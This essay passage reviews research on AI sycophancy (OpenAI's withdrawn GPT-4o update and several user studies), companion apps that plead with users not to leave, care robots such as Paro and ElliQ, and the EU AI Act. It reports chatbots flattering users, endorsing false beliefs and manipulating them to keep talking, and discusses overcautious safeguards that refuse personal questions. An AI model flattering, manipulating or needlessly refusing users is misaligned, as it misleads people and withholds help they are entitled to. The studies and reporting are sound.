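OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add a trial phase for volunteers. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

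The posts show that OpenAI added a reward for users' approval and released the model despite its testers' doubts, but not that the new reward caused the sycophancy. Several things changed at once, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no data. It did not name the primary signal or give its weight, so nobody outside the company can check the explanation. The posts also don't show how many people acted on the model's advice during those few days.

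Users and staff noticed this failure quickly, as Silver and Sutton would expect, because the flattery was crude and any user could receive it. A chatbot that misled only 2% of users, like one that Williams and colleagues studied, might have stayed in use much longer.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

OpenAI's update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which is common in language models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the top-voted reply said that they had. The models sided with the user in 51% of these posts on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former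 supervisor's signature onto a document.

For ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. A chart in the paper suggests that this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. If the increase is relative, the rate is about 58%. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so they mostly reflect American ideas of good advice.

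The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

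In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger in these experiments, and about the same whether people believed a person or a machine wrote the reply.

People also preferred the version that flattered them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports that after the live chat they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They trusted its competence and morals more, and people were equally likely to call the flattering and critical versions objective.

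However, neither chatbot in the live experiment was neutral, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of being told one is right with the effect of being told one is wrong. The experiment also recorded people's intentions straight after one conversation, and any rise or fall in their intention to apologise may not last.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They assigned 1,364 Americans to one of these two, a third chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

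People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social life (5.51 against 5.70). Both differences are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Several expected harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others, and were no less humble about their opinions and no more certain of them. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a neutral conversation did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their critical chatbot, but the two studies addressed different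 questions, so this is only a possibility.

The three-week study also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and they felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A company that waited three weeks for its ratings would still reward flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found the harm in how people felt about their friends and families, which chatbot ratings don't measure.

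### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an artificial friend or partner. They earn money from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

They tested six apps with 200 short conversations each. After four exchanges, the user's side said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The chatbots protested that it was too soon to leave, pleaded not to be abandoned, hinted that they had something left to say, or acted out holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness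 service called Flourish that sold no premium extras, gave no manipulative replies.

The paper calls these real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the user's messages before the goodbye, and the researchers took the goodbye itself from a prepared list. The audit also doesn't show why the apps reply this way. De Freitas and colleagues attribute it to the companies' interest in keeping people talking, and the contrast with Flourish fits that explanation. But on three of the apps they chose popular characters at random, and a character written to be possessive may beg its user to stay even if nobody trained it to prolong conversations.

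To find out whether the tactics work, they had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the experiment. The participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 |
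| Protest that it was too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 1.46 | 55 |
| Acting out grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained why people sent more messages across all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Neither did guilt, though it may need a relationship longer than 15 minutes. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. An app that measured engagement by counting messages would include these attempts to leave.

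A later experiment asked 1,137 people how they would react to such replies from an imaginary company's app. Pleading and arm-grabbing made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, say they would warn others, or think the company deserved to be sued. The hint of one more thing to say did no worse than a neutral reply on any of these measures, so a company that responded to complaints would remove the pleas but keep the hint, which had kept people longest.

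### Signs of weakened judgement in real conversations

All of these studies put people in situations that researchers had arranged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used language models to classify the conversations and summarise them in groups, which protected users' privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

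They looked for three risks: that a user might come to believe something false, hand over her moral judgements, or let the chatbot make personal decisions for her. Severe risk was rare. Severe risk of false belief, the most common kind, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

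The chatbot agreed with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. Users then took those beliefs further. In some of the worst cases, it agreed that relatives or government agencies were plotting against the user. Other people let it write their messages to partners and relatives word for word. Some later regretted sending them and said the words were not their own.

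Sharma and colleagues could usually see only the risk of harm. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not come back to say so.

The numbers may also be rough. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, without knowing the person. They report that the classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose measure of agreement because the scale has only four levels.

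The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was far below average when there were signs, often a statement of regret, that the user had acted against their values. As with the hidden hospital letter, ratings don't reflect harm that the person does not notice.

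Companies don't train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts designed to bring out the problem, the researchers picked the answer it scored highest out of 32 from Claude. This did not change the share of harmful answers much, so the reward model did little to discourage people's dependence, though it did not encourage it either.

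Among the rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was due to a change in the chatbot, in its users, or in which users left ratings.

### Newer chatbots

Cheng and colleagues finished testing in August 2025, and the newest model they list is GPT-5. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and there is less evidence about their successors. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told a recent version of ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. When she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes" and added qualifications. She also reports that users disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved. In Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, ChatGPT on its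 standard settings approved a plan to wallpaper a flat with aluminium foil. These are single trials, and a chatbot's answer can vary between attempts.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model on its default settings. People who were challenged felt they learned more, but they liked the agreeable chatbot better. The default model had much the same effect as the agreeable one. According to Lee, researchers at Georgia Tech found in simulations that a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. This suggests developers could reduce the problem with little effort.

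### Safeguards that overrule the user

A company worried about flattery and dependence can have its chatbot refuse certain subjects, pass distressed users to a more careful model, or alert staff. Each measure may protect someone in danger, but it can also treat a competent adult as unable to decide for herself.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They argue that people have to discover their own values, and that a chatbot that substitutes its own judgement, "however well-intentioned", risks weakening theirs. But they argue that in an emergency, such as when someone is suicidal or in an abusive home, immediate safety should come first, because a chatbot focused on respecting the person's choices might delay help.

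This distinction is sensible, but a chatbot has to recognise an emergency from text. The same study found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then in 300,000 conversations it would flag 900 of the 1,000 severe cases and 2,990 others. More than three-quarters of the flagged conversations would come from people who were not in severe difficulty, but who might be grieving, angry at a sister or writing a sad story.

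How much these mistakes matter depends on what the chatbot does next. If it answers the question and adds a helpline number, a widow who only wanted to talk about her husband loses very little. If it refuses to go on, she loses the conversation and may learn not to mention him. If it alerts someone, she also loses her privacy. A soft paternalist, as in Mill's example of the bridge, would first ask her whether she is in danger. Asking is easy in a conversation, although a person in real danger may say that she is fine.

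Training a chatbot on a measure of users' independence can lead to this kind of error. In the test of the reward model, the grader counted a response as safe if it refused, asked for consent or sent users back to their own values, and as harmful if it directly answered a question about values. A chatbot trained on that grade could end up never answering personal questions. It would score perfectly but be useless to someone who had thought a matter through and wanted a second opinion.

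Training a chatbot to disagree has a similar flaw. The critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment had instructions to call people's behaviour unjustified whatever they had done. The people it spoke to left less sure that they were right, and more willing to apologise, than those the other chatbot had flattered. Some of the people it criticised were presumably in the right.

People can also suffer when a company changes a chatbot they are attached to. De Freitas and colleagues recall that when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported something like grief. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but the users it hurts have no say in it.

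Withdrawing the GPT-4o update also overrode some users' preferences, since those in the A/B test had seemed to like it. One defence is that they did not know they were choosing flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might trust flattery less if they could recognise it, as they do with an insincere friend, and propose studying notices or training that would help them recognise it. If that worked, a company could inform its users instead of deciding for them.

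### Warmth, honesty and choice in the published rules

OpenAI publishes rules, called the Model Spec, for how its models should behave. OpenAI says these rules explicitly discourage sycophancy and include honesty and transparency among their principles. It wants ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, but concedes that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. It also wants users to have more control over how ChatGPT behaves, where this is "safe and feasible". They can already give it standing instructions, and OpenAI planned to let them choose among several personalities.

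*Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, cites a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that making language models warmer could make them considerably more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. It also cites a survey in which 27% of American adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions, and nearly a third of those people thought of their usual chatbot as a friend.

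Letting users choose a chatbot's personality may not help either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Given a choice of personalities, many people would probably choose the flattery that OpenAI had removed.

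Some users may want a chatbot that always takes their side. A person who has already decided to leave her job, and wants encouragement the evening before, loses little by asking for it, as long as she knows that the chatbot will encourage her whatever she says. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment who called a flattering chatbot objective did not know this. A setting that users choose, plainly labelled as always taking their side, would respect the first person's choice and correct the others' mistake. It would do less for someone who believes that her family is plotting against her, because she may choose that setting and take the chatbot's agreement as proof.

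## Care and companion robots

Some robots for old, ill or lonely people behave as though they enjoyed company. Paro, a furry robot seal, wriggles when someone strokes it, and ElliQ, a talking device that looks like a desk lamp, greets its owner in the morning. Few of these robots receive a reward for making anyone happy, unlike the chatbots that learned from ratings. Their designers decide in advance how they should behave, and care homes and government agencies decide what counts as success, so if a proxy for someone's wellbeing fails here, a person has usually chosen it.

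### What Paro and ElliQ respond to

Takanori Shibata of AIST, a Japanese research institute, began work on Paro, a robot seal, in 1993. He wanted a substitute for the animals that visit hospitals and nursing homes, since some patients fear animals and animals need looking after. Paro weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It has sensors for touch, light, sound, posture and temperature, but none that detect facial expressions. It can move its flippers and tail, open and close its eyes, and cry like a seal.

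The way Paro, a robot seal, learns is the closest thing it has to a prosocial reward. According to *PARO*, a sales brochure, the robot tries to repeat what it did just before someone stroked it and avoids what it did just before someone hit it. Stroking is a proxy for the person's pleasure, but people also stroke things to console them. If a resident strokes the seal each time it whimpers, as she would a crying baby, the brochure's rule implies that it will whimper more, whether she enjoys comforting it or worries about it. Not much worse can happen, because Paro can do little besides move and make noises.

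Shibata's team made the more important choices about Paro's behavior, such as how it reacts to being hit. AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* explains that the seal shows no displeasure when a person with dementia hits it, because a negative reaction might badly upset the patient, but recoils when a person with a developmental disorder does. The team decided which reaction would be good for each group, and Paro does not learn this from experience.

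Since 2022, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics has sold ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone. It stands beside a touch screen, turns its head towards the user and starts conversations unprompted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, describes an 88-year-old widower in New York State whose ElliQ asks how he slept, tells him the weather and takes him on "trips" by showing him pictures of places such as the Grand Canyon. Customers pay $250 upfront and at least $40 a month, though some public programmes provide it free.

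In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024), Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, describe how ElliQ chooses what to suggest. It uses a camera and microphone, and its software considers the user's habits, the sentiment of what they say, the suggestions they have liked before and what is going on in their day. The paper does not say what quantity, if any, the software tries to increase. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that nobody outside the company can tell how ElliQ learns, because the software is proprietary. A camera and a sentiment score would be enough to build a reward for the user's mood, but there is no public evidence that Intuition Robotics has done so.

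Intuition Robotics does have a measure that could go wrong. Broadbent and colleagues write that users' "trust" in ElliQ can be judged from how often, regularly and deeply they talk to it, and on what variety of subjects. The makers of companion apps have a similar incentive to keep people talking, and Intuition Robotics has published a code of ethics to guard against this. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and analyses the code, and two of its seven writers work for the company. The code requires ElliQ to encourage contact with other people and to limit how often it approaches its user each day, but gives no number for that limit. Dor Skuler, the chief executive, told a trade journal that good healthcare providers contact their patients once a month, whereas "We do it 45 times a day" (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026, *Negotiating independence*). That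 figure may include conversations that users started themselves.

### Paro with its robotics switched off

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested Paro on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes, so that residents would not come across another group's seals. In nine homes, 138 residents had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, 140 residents had a Paro with its robotic features disabled, making it a plush toy. The remaining 137 had usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with the same short speech each time and then left, because in earlier studies a helper had always joined in and might have caused the benefit.

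The researchers filmed the residents and timed how long they looked, talked, showed emotion or seemed agitated. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire on how often each resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks. The table shows the differences after ten weeks that were statistically significant, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Paro against the plush toy | Paro against usual care | Plush toy against usual care |
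|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | not compared | not compared |
| Talking | 0.29 more | not compared | not compared |
| Pleasure | none | 0.20 more | none |
| Blank expression | none | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation, on video | none | 0.12 less | none |
| Agitation, rated by staff | none | none | none |

The rows for pleasure and agitation on video do not show that Paro is better than the toy. Paro did significantly better than usual care and the toy did not, but when Moyle and colleagues compared the two seals directly, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The staff ratings are weak evidence either way, because many staff left the questionnaire blank or unfinished.

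Paro's robotic features therefore made people look and talk more, but had no demonstrable further effect on how they felt. A manager who wants residents to respond to something has a reason to buy the robot, while one who wants them calmer could buy a soft toy for much less. Moyle and colleagues recommend a toy animal where money is short. They add that Paro should be used when staff are busy elsewhere and should not replace their time with residents.

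Some of the effect was novelty. Residents with Paro showed more pleasure than those in usual care, by 0.78 standard deviations in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, little of this difference remained, and residents who no longer had the plush toy showed a bigger drop in pleasure than those who had never had one. Residents with Paro also showed more anger than those in usual care in the first and fifth weeks. The videos showed that this came from a few people, who were angry because the seal had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it or someone took it away.

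Relatives' opinions of the robot were more positive than the measured results. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* reports that Moyle's team interviewed 20 relatives, half from each seal group. *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal* (Crist, 2017) quotes Moyle as saying that families "loved the Paro". The families thought the robot prompted more interaction than the toy, which is consistent with the videos.

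### Later trials and reviews

*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 papers on 705 people, which describe nine separate trials according to the review's table. Most tested Paro. Compared with usual care, robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations across four studies and reduced anxiety in two studies with 102 people. They had no significant effect on depression, quality of life or cognitive function. Fan and colleagues judged only one trial to be at low risk of bias from staff and residents knowing who had the robot. The review pooled comparisons with usual care, so it does not show whether a toy would have worked as well.

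An earlier review by Ong and colleagues reached the same conclusions about agitation, depression and quality of life but found no improvement in anxiety. According to *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, it also found better mood and a significant difference in medication use of about half a standard deviation. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (Nam and Park, 2024) pooled 20 randomised trials and found a small overall benefit of 0.286 standard deviations. This benefit was nearly as large at follow-up, whereas the Australian trial found that little lasted.

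Medication use is an important outcome because doctors often give agitated residents psychotropic drugs despite serious side effects. AIST reports that a trial of the robot seal with 60 American patients found a 30% reduction in medicines. A robot that spares a resident a sedative has helped her, whether or not she smiles more. But prescriptions depend on staff and doctors, who usually know which residents have the robot and may expect it to work. A fall in prescriptions shows that staff saw less need for drugs, but researchers would need records of how the residents fared to tell whether they were right.

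Reviewers also disagree about whom Paro helps. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation benefited most. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* cites a review that found Paro more useful in advanced dementia.

Evidence from 2026 has not settled these questions. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) still call the evidence inconsistent in *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, a Japanese study, compared one hour of Paro a week with three. The researchers left out a group without Paro on the grounds that many studies already supported the robot, so the trial can compare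 doses but cannot test whether Paro works.

Talking robots have had less testing. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone. The half who had a care robot became less lonely and depressed than the others. Some groups of people who used another robot, Hyodol, also improved, but not significantly.

Broadbent and colleagues report a survey in which 80% of 173 ElliQ users agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. There was no comparison group. The company had approached 278 people, all of whom had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so the survey missed anyone who gave up in the first month. If none of the 105 who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share of those approached who did would be about 50%, and if all of them did, it would be about 87%. ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself,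 and a user who regards it as a friend may not like to tell it that it hasn't helped. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials.

### Comfort and false belief

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against such robots in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argued that robots cannot meet old people's social and emotional needs because robots do not care about anyone. If a robot comforts someone as a friend would, they argued, it does so because the person mistakes it for something it isn't. They thought it unethical to offer an imitation in place of real company. They also expected care homes short of money to use robots to save on staff, which would leave residents with less human contact even if the robots only did the cleaning.

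Their objection resembles the one to hiding the hospital letter. A lonely man wants somebody to care about him, and a machine that makes him feel cared for improves the proxy, his feeling, without providing anyone who cares.

In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue that a robot can deceive without anyone intending it, if its appearance and behaviour lead a person to a false belief. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, even if nobody profits from it. They worry most about people who overestimate what a robot can do or believe that it has feelings, because such people may trust the robot too much or hand over the care of vulnerable people to it.

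On this test, a resident who thinks Paro is a live seal may come to no harm. She does come to harm if her son sees how content she looks and visits less. In that case the harm comes from his belief about Paro. He knows it is a machine, but he overestimates how much of his company it can replace.

One reply to the Sparrows is that the comfort needs no false belief. The widower with ElliQ told Quiroz-Gutierrez "You feel like a dummy at first" when talking to it, but that it then becomes like having someone in the house. He knows what it is, much as a reader knows that a character in a novel doesn't exist. The Australian trial offers some support, since a seal that did nothing gave residents about as much pleasure as one that responded to them. But most of those residents had severe cognitive impairment, and some may have thought the unresponsive seal was alive too. The researchers filmed the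 residents' behavior but did not ask what they believed.

The benefit is real whatever the person believes, but that is not enough to justify the deception, because the smiles of the woman who never saw her letter were also real. A better defence is that using Paro conceals nothing the person needs to know. The woman lost the chance of treatment because her letter was hidden, whereas a resident who takes a toy for an animal has no decision to make that depends on the difference. Defenders also point out that carers often tell kind lies to people with dementia, but a common practice still needs a justification.

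Intuition Robotics' code forbids ElliQ to pass itself off as human, and Berlinger and colleagues write that ElliQ will remind users that it is a robot if they seem confused. This addresses deception about what ElliQ is, but the Sparrows' objection is about whether it cares, and the company is less careful about that. Skuler calls ElliQ a "digital granddaughter", and Oitzman and Demaitre report that users see it as something between a therapist and a spouse. Berlinger and colleagues acknowledge that the code limits humanlike behaviour without rejecting it.

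The Sparrows wanted older people themselves to judge such robots. Surveys and interviews so far give mixed answers. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* reports that the caregivers gave the risk of loneliness as a reason against robot care. When researchers showed a companion robot to 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka, the participants liked the idea of company but worried about privacy, shallow conversation and losing human contact. People who volunteer for ElliQ have presumably decided that they can live with a robot, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who refused one.

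### When the person says no

A companion robot can override someone in small ways. ElliQ prompts its users several times a day, and Broadbent and colleagues found that some of them were surprised or annoyed by this. The widower sometimes has to tell his robot to leave him alone for a while. In other studies, people have called robots that speak first intrusive, rude or patronising, or felt that such robots threatened their independence. A reminder that the user can dismiss takes away very little freedom. How the robot responds to a refusal matters more.

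In 2008 Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed EthEl, a system that reminds a patient to take her medicine and decides whether to accept a refusal, remind her again or notify the person overseeing her care. The overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the dose could do, and how long either would take. EthEl weighs these against respect for the patient's choice, using a principle that a learning program extracted from ethicists' judgements of example cases. It accepts her refusal of a vitamin she doesn't need, but if she refuses a heart drug she must have within hours, it reminds her and eventually notifies the overseer.

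EthEl's calculation depends on the medicine and the time, but leaves out the patient's reasons for refusing a dose. She may have forgotten what the pill is for, or her doctor may have told her that morning to stop taking it. A soft paternalist would find out the reason, and a robot that can hold a conversation could at least ask.

ElliQ asks for agreement earlier. If a relative suggests a goal, such as more walking, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if the user accepts. Oitzman and Demaitre report that the company applies the same rule to clinicians' goals. Berlinger and colleagues describe an exception in which health professionals set some goals themselves, including medication instructions, once a user has connected ElliQ to them. The user has agreed to the connection, but not necessarily to each instruction.

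Monitoring raises a harder problem about consent. ElliQ can now calculate a standard score for how independently someone lives by asking about everyday things such as a trip to the market, and the company says it can share the score with Medicaid, the American public health insurer, or with providers of long-term care. The code allows ElliQ to share data only with specific permission from a user who understands what he is consenting to. If a user gives that permission in spring and mentions to ElliQ in autumn, as he might to a friend, that a neighbour now does his shopping, his score falls. He has technically agreed to this, but he may not remember during a chat that his answers count as a test, and ElliQ's friendly manner makes it easier to forget. A reminder before such questions would be more honest, though some people would then claim to manage better than they do.

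The company also says that ElliQ can warn relatives and clinicians when someone's sleep, mood or activity changes. Relatives sometimes pay for the device, and while building it, the team discussed whether paying entitled relatives to the data and decided that the user should control it. This rule works well for a man who doesn't want his daughter to know how badly he sleeps. It protects him less well if he has become too confused to judge the risk, and a robot would have to assess his competence to tell these cases apart. A mistake could reveal something he wanted to keep private or leave him without help.

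A robot can also refuse or block an action. ElliQ cannot handle its user's money even if asked, which protects him from fraud but denies him a convenience he might have wanted. It sits on a table and cannot physically stop him from doing anything, but the Sharkeys worried in *Granny and the Robots* (2012) about robots that could. Few people would object to a robot that switches off a forgotten cooker, but the same reasoning could lead to one that stops its owner from climbing on a chair to reach a shelf.

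In *Moral Psychology of Nursing Robots* (2023), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues had more than 2,000 people read stories in which a doctor ordered a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants preferred nurses who disobeyed and respected the patient's refusal, and they disapproved more of forced medication by a robot than by a human. Being told that the robot was highly competent, or whether the patient lived or died, did not change this. These were onlookers' judgements about imagined patients, and they don't show how a robot should persuade someone to take a medicine she needs.

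### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned two practices that bear on these robots. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Under both bans, the practice must materially distort the person's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban on manipulation also requires that the practice appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. Neither ban requires that anyone intended these effects.

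Ordinary use of Paro almost certainly falls outside both bans. A resident may believe the seal is alive, but the belief does not lead her to make a harmful decision. The Act's preamble also exempts lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, such as consent from patients or their legal representatives.

A talking companion could come closer to being banned if it complained whenever its owner went out and, over a year, she stopped seeing her friends. The law's preamble counts psychological harm and harm that builds up over time. Her age could make her vulnerable in the law's sense, so the ban on exploiting vulnerability might apply. A regulator would still have to show that she stayed at home because of the robot and not because of, for example, a bad knee. Nobody designed the imaginary robot that learned to hide hospital letters to deceive, so a lawyer could dispute whether its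 technique was "purposefully" deceptive. The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not contain that word, so it would probably be easier to apply.

The Act applies to any system that a company sells or puts into use in the EU, wherever the company is based. ElliQ was available only to American customers in 2024, apart from a few programmes in Canada, so the Act would not apply to it there. A similar robot in the EU would also have to make clear to users that they were dealing with an AI, unless this was obvious. Neither ban would prevent it from reminding a user too often or telling her daughter something she had asked it to keep private, since a robot can do both without manipulating her. European data protection law would govern the disclosure to her daughter.

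## Human carers who sedate, deceive or overrule

Some of the hope for caring machines comes from the observation that people rarely drug or deceive those they look after. American nursing homes are a good place to test how rare this is, because they have to report which residents take antipsychotic drugs.

### Drugs that quiet residents

Doctors prescribe antipsychotics for disorders such as schizophrenia, but the drugs can also sedate. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia, and requires manufacturers to warn that they may increase the risk of death in older patients who have it. The American Psychiatric Association sees little benefit for these patients, and accepts the drugs only when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient and staff have already tried other approaches. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, forbids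 nursing homes to sedate residents for the convenience of staff, a practice called chemical restraint.

*Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes what inspectors found in 40 homes. A home in Pennsylvania gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 years old who carried dolls and talked happily about her babies. A home in Virginia gave one to a woman who shouted at night when staff took too long to answer her call light, though stopping her shouting with a drug would not make staff answer any sooner.

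Staff sometimes knew a gentler method. A 102-year-old woman fought staff when they changed her brief, but one nurse found that she cooperated if somebody explained what was happening. Another resident disliked the shower spray and was much calmer when staff poured water from a cup, but her care plan did not mention the cup. Both women received antipsychotics. In another home, a man with dementia became a little more agitated and his doctor raised his dose. He turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, even singing, but the home did not review the higher dose.

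Some staff were frank about their reasons. A psychiatrist told an inspector that the drugs mostly benefited the staff, and a director of nursing called medication "fastest and easiest".

These cases show how misuse happens but not how often. WTVR's *Nursing homes misused antipsychotic drugs to control residents' harmless behavior* reports that inspections from 2018 to 2021 found violations. In The Spokesman-Review's *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them, OIG says*, the industry's lobbying group objects that the watchdog picked very few homes and that they don't indicate national trends.

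*Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023) gives better figures. It compares the assessments that homes send to the regulator with insurance claims for 238,778 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019. In any three-month period, both records showed an antipsychotic for about 16% of residents. More than three-quarters of these, or about one in eight of all residents, had no diagnosis that the regulator accepts as a reason for the drug, or had one only in the home's own assessment. Some of them will have been violent or terrified, so the share sedated for other people's convenience is probably lower, but these records cannot show how much lower.

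*Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes a dispute that is harder to judge. A Michigan home asked the sons of an 85-year-old woman with dementia for permission to sedate her. According to its logs, she had hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least ten days in a month while they helped her wash, dress or use the bathroom. Her sons feared the drugs' risks. The family is now suing the home over alleged emotional abuse and wrongful eviction, and the home calls what it gave her routine medication. The aides had a right not to be hit, and sedation might also have spared the woman some distress, but a log of blows to aides doesn't measure her distress.

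### A measure that homes learned to lower

In 2012 the regulator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), began publishing the percentage of each home's residents who received antipsychotics. In 2015 it added this figure to the star ratings that help families choose a home. The figure excludes residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, to avoid penalising homes for caring for them. Chen and Grabowski cite a 33% fall in potentially inappropriate use in the five years after 2012, and Fortune (2023) put the official rate at under 20%.

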